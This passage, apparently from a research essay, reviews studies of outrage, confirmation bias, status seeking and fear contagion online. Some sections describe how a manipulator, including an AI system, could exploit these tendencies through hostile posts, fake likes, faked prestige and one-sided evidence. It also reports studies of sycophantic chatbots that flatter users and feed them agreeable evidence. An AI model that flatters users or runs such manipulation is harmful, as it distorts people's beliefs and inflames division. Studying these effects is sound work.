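Readers also tend to overestimate how angry other people are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used software to spot tweets about contentious American politics as they appeared. They messaged the tweets' authors within 15 minutes to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing, and later asked other people to guess these feelings from the tweets. In three studies, readers rated the authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the authors had. They did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage slightly more.

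Some of the gap may come from the people who wrote the posts. Someone who writes a furious post to impress their own side may not feel furious, so readers can understand the words correctly and be wrong only about the feeling behind them. The writers may also have played down their anger when a university asked about it.

In a further experiment, Brady and colleagues built two feeds of tweets whose authors had reported equal outrage, but one feed used tweets that readers tended to misjudge as angrier than they were. People who saw that feed thought the whole network was angrier. In another experiment, the misjudged tweets also led people to believe that outrage was more acceptable in the network and that its members were more extreme and disliked the other party more. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that an error in the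 original data processing had duplicated some observations, but the results held after he corrected it. Because he reanalyzed the same data, a study with new participants would still be useful.

A small minority contributes most of this material. Robertson and colleagues report that 10% of users write 97% of the political posts on Twitter. Other researchers find that people who are hostile online are about as hostile offline, and conclude that the internet mainly makes them easier to see. Robertson and colleagues reply that greater visibility is itself a change, because everyone else now spends time in a more hostile place. Both could be right, and a manipulator could benefit without making anyone angrier if people wrongly come to believe that their neighbours are furious.

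### How a persuasive system could use outrage

A system exploiting these tendencies would have to choose a grievance, put it into words and reward people for joining in. The evidence for each step is uneven.

The Weibo figures suggest that an accusation against an identifiable person would spread more easily than a complaint about a policy. But Li and colleagues observed which existing stories spread, and did not test whether anyone could predict this in advance. Repeating one story may also weaken it. In an abstract reproduced in Lewis (2025), *Normalizing*, Daniel Effron and William Brady propose that repeatedly hearing the same information about a transgression dulls people's emotions, which can make them condemn it less. They describe this as one of two competing processes, so repetition will not always have that effect.

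Language models can write hostile political posts, sometimes to excess. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) used X data from the 2024 US election to simulate political discussion with language models. Giving the models richer context made them more consistent but also amplified polarization and harmful language. By contrast, when GPT-4, an older model, impersonated Reddit users in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), it readily agreed with a community but seldom dissented, and tended not to write violent text.

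It is less clear whether people respond more to AI-written outrage than to human-written outrage. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a model trained on randomly chosen comments with one trained on the most-liked comments. The second model's comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, against 2.20 for the first, but no audience saw them. A model trained on extreme climate denial scored only slightly higher than one trained on climate denial (2.37 against 1.91), and one trained to express belief in climate change scored higher than both, at 3.23.

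Two other studies address the question only indirectly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), posts by language models drew slightly more engagement than posts by humans (0.20 standard deviations), but the posts were appeals for donations. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined toxic posts on a network of AI agents. Among the agents that wrote such posts, 80% got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. The audience was also made up of AI agents, which may not react as people do.

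None of these studies placed AI-written outrage in people's ordinary feeds and measured whether they shared it. Two separate findings suggest that they would: moral-emotional wording makes people more willing to share a message, and language models can write in a hostile political style. The inference is reasonable, since people would probably react similarly to the same words whether a person or a machine wrote them. But it gives no reason to expect AI-written outrage to spread further per post than human-written outrage.

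Rewarding those who join in is the most speculative part. Five extra likes would double the feedback for an ordinary user whose posts usually get five, whereas a politician who usually gets 10,000 would need another 10,000. If the 2021 correlation is causal, and if likes from a campaign's accounts work as well as genuine ones, the ordinary user would express 2–3% more outrage the next day. Both conditions are assumptions, and Brady and colleagues did not test likes from a coordinated campaign.

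Even outrage that spreads widely may not get people to act. Leach (2025), in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, found that petitions expressing more outrage tended to be shared more widely. The analysis covered more than a million posts linking to the petition site Change.org, according to Dolan (2025) in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*. Wider sharing brought more signatures, but among petitions shared equally widely, the angrier ones tended to get fewer. Petitions with language about group identity, helping others and the ability to make a difference tended to get more signatures but were not shared more.

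An experiment with AI conversations also found no special advantage for emotional appeals. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models use one of eight strategies to ask British adults to sign real petitions. One strategy, "emotional activation", drew on both empathy and moral outrage. All eight raised signing rates, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Emotional activation ranked below helping people plan when and how to act, building up commitments gradually, and combining all the strategies. The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

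## Confirmation bias: agreement, flattery and separate realities

The AI models that asked people to sign petitions mostly changed the behaviour of those who already supported the cause. Confirmation bias gives a manipulator another reason to target people who already agree with a message, because they may be more likely to come across it, accept it and remember it. The evidence that they remember it better is much weaker than the evidence for the other two tendencies.

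### Choosing, judging and remembering

People often steer themselves towards information they agree with, without noticing. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" instead of the neutral "caffeine health effects". The search engine returns pages about risks, and the person assumes they fairly represent caffeine's effects.

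People's choice of information also depends on their motives. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility* describes a meta-analysis in which people favoured agreeable information when they wanted to defend a view, while wanting to get the facts right could lead them to sources that contradicted it. People may also see mostly agreeable information without choosing it. According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*, the psychologists Freedman and Sears argued that factors such as education, occupation and social connections explain most of this pattern. For example, a farmer may hear only other farmers' opinions of a water tax without having avoided anyone else's.

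The evidence for lenient judging is more direct. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them to be weaker. Some of this is reasonable, since anyone with good grounds for a belief should check a surprising claim carefully. It becomes a bias when the same person would have accepted an equally flawed argument for their own side.

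That extra scrutiny may be why people don't reliably remember information better when they agree with it. The meta-analysis in *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* found only inconsistent evidence for this effect. People often study opposing information closely and then remember it fairly well. *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory* tested people's memory of advertisements about abortion. They recognised images from advertisements they agreed with and disagreed with about equally well. On multiple-choice questions, people with a stronger urge to correct others' opinions remembered more of the material they disagreed with. A manipulator therefore can't rely on people forgetting the other side's case.

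### The death penalty experiment

In the best-known demonstration of lenient judging, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not, together with criticisms of both.

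On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. When the researchers asked how the same mixed evidence had changed each group's views, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

At first, after reading only a short summary of the study that found no deterrence, students who supported the death penalty said it had moved them 0.7 points against it. Once they had read the details and criticisms, they said the same study had left them 0.7 points more in favour. The details may have given them points to dispute.

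Later researchers have repeatedly found that each camp rates its own side's evidence more highly, but the polarization has not replicated well. The students estimated how much their own attitudes had changed, which people may not do accurately. Replications that compared attitudes before and after the reading found no overall polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that people occasionally move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Others went from having no opinion to a moderate one.

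The original experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read both studies. The political scientist Alexander Coppock and a colleague repeated it with a comparison group. Participants who read mixed evidence gave much the same answers as the Stanford students, and also said their views had moved apart. But the researchers randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, and both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they read. People can apparently rate a study as poor and still be influenced by it.

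### How balanced evidence can produce certainty

Lenient judging could still matter a great deal if it applies to many pieces of evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1, and then sees five pieces of evidence for it and five against. Each supporting piece is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and each opposing piece is three times as likely to appear if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the reader should multiply the odds by three for each supporting piece and divide them by three for each opposing one, which leaves the reader at 50%.

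A biased reader multiplies the odds by the full 3 for each of the five favourable items but divides by only 1.5 for each of the five opposing ones. The odds become 3⁵ ÷ 1.5⁵, or 32 to 1, which makes this reader about 97% sure.

| Reader | Items seen | Final odds | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 5 for, 5 against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Discounts opposing items | 5 for, 5 against | 32 to 1 | 97% |
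| Discounts favourable items | 5 for, 5 against | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| Unbiased, with a one-sided feed | 5 for, 1 against | 81 to 1 | 99% |

The two biased readers have read the same material but are nearly certain of opposite things. The reader with the one-sided feed judges every item fairly but is even surer than the reader at 97%, and doesn't know that four opposing items are missing. In this example, choosing what people see makes a reader more certain than exploiting how they judge it.

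A biased reader who discounts opposing evidence still moves in the right direction, but too little. One more opposing item would take their odds from 32 to 1 down to about 21 to 1, when it should take them down to about 11 to 1. The evidence would backfire only if the reader treated an argument against the claim as support for it.

### Whether both camps move together

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that backfiring is largely a product of weak research designs. Across a series of randomised experiments, he finds that new information moves people from opposing groups in the same direction and by about the same small amount. An argument for immigration, for example, makes both supporters and opponents slightly more favourable to it. The gap between them remains, so their opinions look like two parallel lines on a graph. Coppock says it would be far too broad to claim that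 this happens with every message and every person.

If people respond to information so similarly, something else must explain why they disagree so much. The main explanations Coppock proposes are that opposing groups receive different information and that people take cues from their own group, such as learning which policy their party supports. He treats these cues separately from persuasive information, so his results don't imply that Democrats and Republicans would react alike to a party leader's endorsement.

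What would work for a manipulator depends on which of these views is right. If opposing evidence backfires, someone who wants to divide a country could send each camp the other side's best arguments. If people only discount opposing evidence, a steady supply of mixed evidence would be enough to push the camps apart. If Coppock is right, both plans would fail, and the manipulator would need to get different material to each camp. But good arguments would then shift opponents' views about as much as supporters', which would help anyone trying to win converts.

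The experiments count heavily against backfiring as a general rule. They are less decisive against discounting, because when two people move the same number of points on a survey scale, researchers can't easily tell whether they gave the evidence equal weight. Evidence that triples the odds of a claim being true should move someone from 50% to 75% confidence, but someone already at 90% only to about 96%.

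### How many people live in echo chambers

If different information keeps the camps apart, it matters how many people hear only one side. *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers* used surveys from seven countries and estimated that about 5% of internet news users were in left-wing or right-wing echo chambers. In every country, more people used no online news at all than were in these echo chambers. A research summary by the website RDI puts the American figure closer to 10% and cites a 2021 study in the United Kingdom that found about 2% of people in a left-wing echo chamber and 5% in a right-wing one.

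These figures depend on the threshold researchers choose. The University of Pennsylvania's *On partisan "Echo Chambers"* lets readers count people who get most of their news from highly partisan sources, with "most" set at either 50% or 75% of what they read. Its data cover only desktop computers, so people may see much more or much less partisan news on their phones. The Reuters Institute also notes that most people spend limited time with news of any kind, so their news diet is a poor guide to everything they hear about politics.

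Some of the rest comes from conversation, where the evidence for an effect is better. De Kleer's *Echo Chambers Polarize* describes how Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley had strangers discuss politics over Zoom for 30 minutes. People who talked only with their own side became more polarized than people in mixed groups. By contrast, researchers who reduced the like-minded posts in people's Facebook feeds found no measurable change in those users' political attitudes.

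So most people are not sealed into separate bubbles, contrary to the popular picture. This limits a manipulator less than it might seem, because even the reader with the one-sided feed saw one opposing item. A partial imbalance could be enough if people don't allow for it. But in practice many people know that their newspaper has a slant, and they hear the other side's arguments, even if only to mock them.

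### Chatbots that agree with everyone

An AI system that tends to agree with or flatter its users, a tendency called sycophancy, could give them one-sided information even if they have no partisan newspaper or like-minded friends. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can support a user's hunch when no existing page does. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to improve it, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The Centre for Future Generations reports that models also become more likely to agree with a user when they have more information about that person.

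Batista and Griffiths tested what this does to people's reasoning. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, using further examples from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", an agreeable chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule and so doesn't show which is right. Among people who received random examples, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those using the default chatbot did, and it inflated their confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic. When the researchers told the chatbot to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the default. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the flattery.

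The researchers also argue mathematically that even a perfectly rational person with no confirmation bias would go wrong here. The person only has to believe that the examples are a fair sample, when the chatbot has picked them to suit the person's guess.

Suppose that 1,000 people each think there is a 50% chance that a council leader took a bribe. Half of them happen to ask a chatbot why she might be guilty, and half ask why she might be innocent. The chatbot gives each person five pieces of evidence for the side they asked about, each strong enough to triple the odds in that side's favor. If they treat this evidence as a fair sample, 500 people end up more than 99% sure that she took the bribe and 500 end up equally sure that she didn't. The average belief is still 50%, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change.

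Political questions differ from a number puzzle because people already have opinions and have heard some of the arguments. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the other two experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

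Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they came from a brief conversation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the version without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

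The third experiment tested the effects of facts and flattery separately. A one-sided selection of facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. Removing all the compliments from a chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant without making it any less polarizing. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they were least suspicious of the chatbots that made their views more extreme.

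Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Then, in three experiments with 2,405 people, they compared chatbot replies that took the user's side with replies that disapproved. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

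In another of the experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not detectably reduce its effect on their judgement, so labelling looks like a weak defence. However, Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. They also asked people whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

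### Evidence that ordinary chatbots bring people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to these worries. The study gave 1,500 people a mix of 30 tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting the stock market and choosing how far to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

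Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the actual result to the chatbot still raising enough points that people had overlooked. Someone who already knows why they favour an option learns little from hearing those reasons again, but may learn a lot from one good objection. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate.

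When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be much more agreeable, it did less to bring people together, but it did not push them further apart than people who had decided alone. Rathje and colleagues, however, found that an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme. The topics may explain the difference, because many people have settled views on gun control, while most participants had probably never thought about Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks before. The two teams also gave their chatbots different instructions. Neither found that an ordinary chatbot made people more extreme on average, so the risk is greater when somebody deliberately sets one up to agree.

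It is also unclear how much agreement people want. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less, and that existing models may already be about as agreeable as people like. But in five studies with 3,075 people, reported by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a majority preferred sycophantic responses because they felt understood, not because of the quality of the advice. People may want a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel with a sister more than to endorse their guess about share prices.

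### Why hardening views is easier than converting opponents

If both readers start out 97% confident, the biased reader would need nine opposing items in a row to drop below 50%, because each one counts for so little, while a fair reader would need four. A single agreeable item takes the biased reader to 99%. If people discount evidence in this way, a manipulator gets much more from telling them what they already believe than from contradicting them.

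Coppock's view leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. An opponent who reads an argument may move as far as a supporter would, but has to read it first. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them and thought the ones that challenged them were biased. Outside an experiment, they could close the conversation. People who stay and listen can still change their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that chatbots that argue with facts can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

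Divisions between groups also depend on what people expect of each other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that took on a partisan identity. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with people in its own party or agreeing with people in the other. A campaign to keep groups divided would benefit if such conversations remained rare.

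Hardening people's views has limited value in an election, because making supporters surer wins no extra votes unless more of them turn out. It is more useful for preventing a compromise. A negotiator whose supporters are 97% sure they are right has much less room to concede than one whose supporters are 60% sure.

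## Status competition: likes, prestige and hostility between groups

A party leader who offers a compromise risks losing supporters to a rival who refuses to compromise, even if the rival has no better arguments. People care about their standing in a group, and a manipulator can appeal to that without changing anyone's view of the facts.

People gain status mainly through prestige or dominance. Prestige comes from competence that others freely defer to, while dominance comes from intimidation, as Niazi explains in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026). A surgeon has prestige if her colleagues ask her for advice, and dominance if they are afraid to contradict her.

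People in an office or a village have to guess how much others respect them, but social media platforms show them a number, such as a count of likes. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that people want attention and recognition because these bring status, so they repeat whatever the platform's algorithms reward. If that is right, anyone who can change the numbers has some influence over what people post.

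### Posting for likes

A rat that gets more food for pressing a lever presses it faster, because each idle minute costs it more. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted a model of this behaviour to people who post pictures for likes. In simple form, the model gives each post a value:

net reward = likes − C/τ − R × τ

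Here τ (tau) is the time since the previous post, C is how much effort posting takes for that person, and R is the average reward they have come to expect per day. The effort term, C/τ, is large when the person posts again quickly, and the last term is large when they wait, because they are missing out on likes.

For a given number of likes, the net reward is highest when τ, the gap between posts, equals the square root of C/R, where R is the number of likes a person expects per day. In an invented example where C is 40, someone who expects 10 likes a day does best with a gap of two days. If they come to expect 40 likes a day, the best gap falls to one day. In the model, people learn by trial and error rather than by calculation. If waiting longer than last time turns out badly, they wait less before the next post, and R also moves up or down with each result.

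The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it described the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. The gap between posts was about eight hours (18%) shorter when a user's expected reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter.

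People may post more and get more likes at the same time without the likes causing the extra posts, as when a gardener's roses have just opened. So Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, which appeared to come from other participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. The effect was weaker among people with more Instagram followers.

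The model covers only the timing of posts, not their content, so it adds only indirect support to the earlier finding that likes reinforce outrage. It also doesn't show that people are competing for likes, since someone may enjoy a like from a friend without caring how many anyone else got. The forum data gave some preliminary signs that other people's likes mattered too, but Lindström and colleagues warn that there could be other explanations. They took no brain measurements, so their study doesn't test the popular idea that likes work by releasing dopamine. Niazi considers the direct neural evidence on digital prestige limited.

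### Copying people who look successful

Status also affects whom people learn from. In *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) argue that people are biased towards learning from "PRIME" information, which stands for prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional. Brady explains in an article for The Conversation that these biases were once useful because, for example, successful people often know something worth copying. Ranking systems built for engagement then show people more PRIME information because people react to it. This framework draws together many separate findings, and no single experiment tests all of it.

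Prestige is a useful guide only if it is rare and the people who seem successful really are, according to Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by social media*. Its example of faked success is a studio that looks like the inside of a private jet, which anyone can hire for $64 an hour.

Some invented figures show how faking can ruin such a signal. Suppose that 10% of the people who give investment advice online have made a fortune from investing. Of these, 80% post pictures of private jets, and so do 5% of the others. A follower who sees a jet can then be 64% confident that the adviser is a success (0.08 ÷ 0.125). Once studios are cheap and 60% of the others post jets, the same picture justifies only 13% confidence, hardly more than the 10% justified without it. But a follower who learned to trust these pictures when they were rare may keep trusting them.

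People can be discerning about prestige when they know where it came from. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020), 269 people answered 100 quiz questions in groups of about ten, and on any question they could copy someone else's answer instead of giving their own. In the second part of the quiz, some groups could see how often each player had been copied in the first part, when copiers had known the players' scores. This made popularity a fair sign of knowledge, and participants preferred to copy the players who had been copied most. Participants showed no such preference in groups where the early copiers had seen only random ID numbers, or where participants could look at the scores directly.

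An earlier experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, which Brand and colleagues describe, was less reassuring. Participants designed an artefact on a computer and could see how long others had supposedly spent looking at each person's work. The researchers had made up these times, yet participants relied on them as often as on actual scores. But participants saw the scores only in the last few rounds, and may have got used to the viewing times by then.

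What participants knew may explain the difference between the experiments. Those in Brand and colleagues' random-ID groups had done the early copying themselves, so they knew it was meaningless. Someone who sees an account with 200,000 followers usually doesn't know why people followed it or whether the owner bought followers.

### Attacking the other side

Groups also compete for status, and people can raise their own side's standing by disparaging the other. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to Democrats or Republicans, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist", and the emotional words. They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each additional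 word of either kind, adjusting for factors such as the account's follower count.

| Each additional word of this type | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| About the other party | +67% |
| About the author's own party | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The effect of words about the other party was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. This effect did not differ detectably between the two parties or the two platforms.

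Some posts that mention an opponent are news rather than attacks. One of the most widely shared posts from liberal outlets announced that the House had impeached President Trump, and it probably spread because the news was important. But each word about the other party was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, which supports the researchers' interpretation that hostility is involved. To check whether a few famous names were responsible for the effect, they counted only general labels for the other side, and the effect was even larger, at 91%.

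The study still can't show that mentioning opponents causes people to share a post. Rathje and colleagues did not know who shared the posts or how far the platforms' ranking had promoted them. Their data also come from one very polarized country, mostly from 2016 to 2020.

Later work suggests that the pattern depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at posts by partisan American accounts in 2024. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement. But right after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, and again after Joe Biden ended his campaign, expressions of solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement much better than usual. People who feel that their group is threatened may want to support each other before they want to attack the other side.

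### Who is hostile online

People who are hostile online tend to be about as hostile offline, where fewer others see it. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) found that they also tend to have a strong drive for status and seem to use intimidation deliberately. Its eight studies, with 8,434 people, tested several versions of the common explanation that screens make ordinary people hostile because they can't see the other person's face and needn't give their own name. The studies found little support for it.

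Bor and Petersen also found that people don't systematically misread online messages. This and the earlier finding that readers overestimate the outrage of people who tweet can both be true. Bor and Petersen tested whether people see more hostility in a message because it is online, whereas the outrage studies compared readers' guesses with what the people who tweeted said they felt. Readers could overestimate anger equally online and offline.

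*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline and scored higher on status seeking, a willingness to take risks for status. PsyPost's *Algorithms and outrage* describes this trait as an orientation towards dominance. However, these are survey answers, and people who admit to insulting others online are probably also more willing to admit to doing it in person. This could make online and offline hostility look more closely related than they are.

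Some people may want to bring down the whole political order. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, surveyed 10,921 Americans across eight studies and measured this wish with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". The need for chaos was highest among people who both sought dominance and felt pushed to the margins of society, particularly those who felt they had personally lost status.

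People who scored one standard deviation higher on need for chaos were more willing to share hostile rumours, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The study used real rumours, such as a claim that Barack Obama was running a "shadow government". People with a high need for chaos were willing to share rumours about either party, including their own. They said they wanted to mobilise others against groups they disliked, or to amuse their friends. They were slightly less likely than others to say they chose a rumour because it was close to the truth.

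Most people scored very low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average in one broad sample was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so even someone one standard deviation above average, at 0.39, disagreed with the statements overall. Petersen and colleagues measured what people said they might share, not what they actually shared. An earlier Twitter study involving two of the same researchers reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021). The two findings are compatible if chaos-seekers are a small group and ordinary partisans a much larger one.

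If hostility wins people status, they should want to post hostile comments under their own names. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website, where commenters could choose whether to show their names publicly, and about 71% did. About a fifth of all comments contained at least one insult, swearword or expression of disgust, and named commenters used slightly more of these than anonymous ones. The gap was wider on controversial petitions and those linked to a scandal.

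Rost and colleagues explain this as people enforcing social norms. They argue that people who think they are standing up for what is right have no reason to hide, and that criticism carries more weight with a name attached. Recognition from like-minded people is only one of the benefits they mention. The difference was small, and the study can't show what caused it. People who feel strongly may both swear more and sign more openly, even if they get no recognition for it. The website also had everyone's name on file, so nobody was fully anonymous. Most readers of a petition's comments probably agreed with it, whereas someone insulting strangers on a hostile forum may prefer a pseudonym.

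### How a manipulator could use status

The simplest approach would be to find people who already argue for a useful position and give them attention. Lindström and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, because fake likes from the researchers made people post faster. But more than tripling the average likes per post, from 4.5 to 14.5, shortened the gaps between posts by only about a tenth. At that rate, someone who normally posts ten times a week would post about eleven times. The experiment also lasted only 25 minutes and involved memes, so the effect on political posts over several months could be larger or smaller.

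A campaign could also make a position look prestigious, for example by having apparently successful people endorse it. Atkisson and colleagues used made-up viewing times, and their results suggest that false signals of prestige can influence whom people copy. But their task and Brand and colleagues' quiz both had scores that showed who was doing well. Political opinions have no such scores, so people might rely on prestige more, but they might also recognise it only in people from their own side.

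Setting groups against each other may need the least effort, since politicians and news outlets already do it constantly. But this also means a campaign's attacks would have to compete with many genuine ones. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that offline events drove all the major shifts in hostility on American Twitter during 2020. A manipulator would probably have more effect by exploiting a real crisis than by trying to start a conflict without one.

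Each of these studies tests one step in the process. Lindström and colleagues did not examine whether people who received extra likes influenced others, and Rathje and colleagues did not measure whether posts about the other party made readers more hostile to it.

### What a hostile minority says about everyone else

A few people write much of the political material online, so a change in what people see there may be poor evidence of a change in the population. In a hypothetical town forum with 1,000 members, 30 hostile members each write 20 comments a day, while the other 970 each write one every five days. The hostile members make up 3% of the forum but write 76% of its comments. If a campaign encourages them to post twice as much, their share rises to 86%. Someone judging the town by the tone of the comments would conclude that it had become angrier, even though nobody had changed their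 mind.

A survey of the same town would find no change in opinion, but that result could also mislead, because the thirty might drive a councillor to resign or persuade moderate members to stop commenting without changing anyone's mind.

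## Fear contagion: how alarm spreads and when it moves behaviour

Fear can also change what happens in a town without changing many people's opinions. Suppose a message claims the local bank is about to close. One customer hasn't read it but feels uneasy because her friends sound worried. Another forwards it to his family, just in case. A shopkeeper thinks the message is nonsense but withdraws his savings because he expects everyone else to panic.

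Catching an emotion, passing on a warning and acting on what others might do are separate processes, though all three are easily described as panic spreading. *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information* similarly separates the spread of information about a risk from the spread of behaviour. A manipulator who triggers one of these processes may not trigger the others.

### Catching an emotion

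*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known experiment on whether emotions spread through social media. For one week in January 2012, the researchers changed how many emotional posts 689,003 people saw in their Facebook feeds. For some people, Facebook left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. For comparison groups, it left out a similar number of posts at random.

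When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect, with negative words down by 0.07 points and positive words up by 0.06. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. At the study's average of roughly 40 words per post, the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word in every 25 posts.

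Kramer and colleagues argue that such effects still matter on a platform of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They also note that they changed people's feeds only a little, so a stronger intervention might do more. But they counted words instead of measuring feelings, and someone may leave out a cheerful remark because it seems out of place among gloomy posts. The software also counted "not happy" as positive. It grouped fear with sadness and anger, so the experiment provides little evidence about fear in particular.

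The experiment caused a dispute because Facebook had not told people they were taking part. The researchers treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them were based, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, defended the decision to publish in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, but was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully met the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. He also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on this. The objections did not affect the study's finding.

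### Retelling a warning

People who pass on a warning in their own words tend to lose the facts faster than the sense of danger. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, had people pass on information about the antibacterial chemical triclosan in chains of ten. The messages became shorter, less accurate and quite different from chain to chain. People's judgements of the risk were passed on more faithfully, because each person adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small biases tended to become more extreme.

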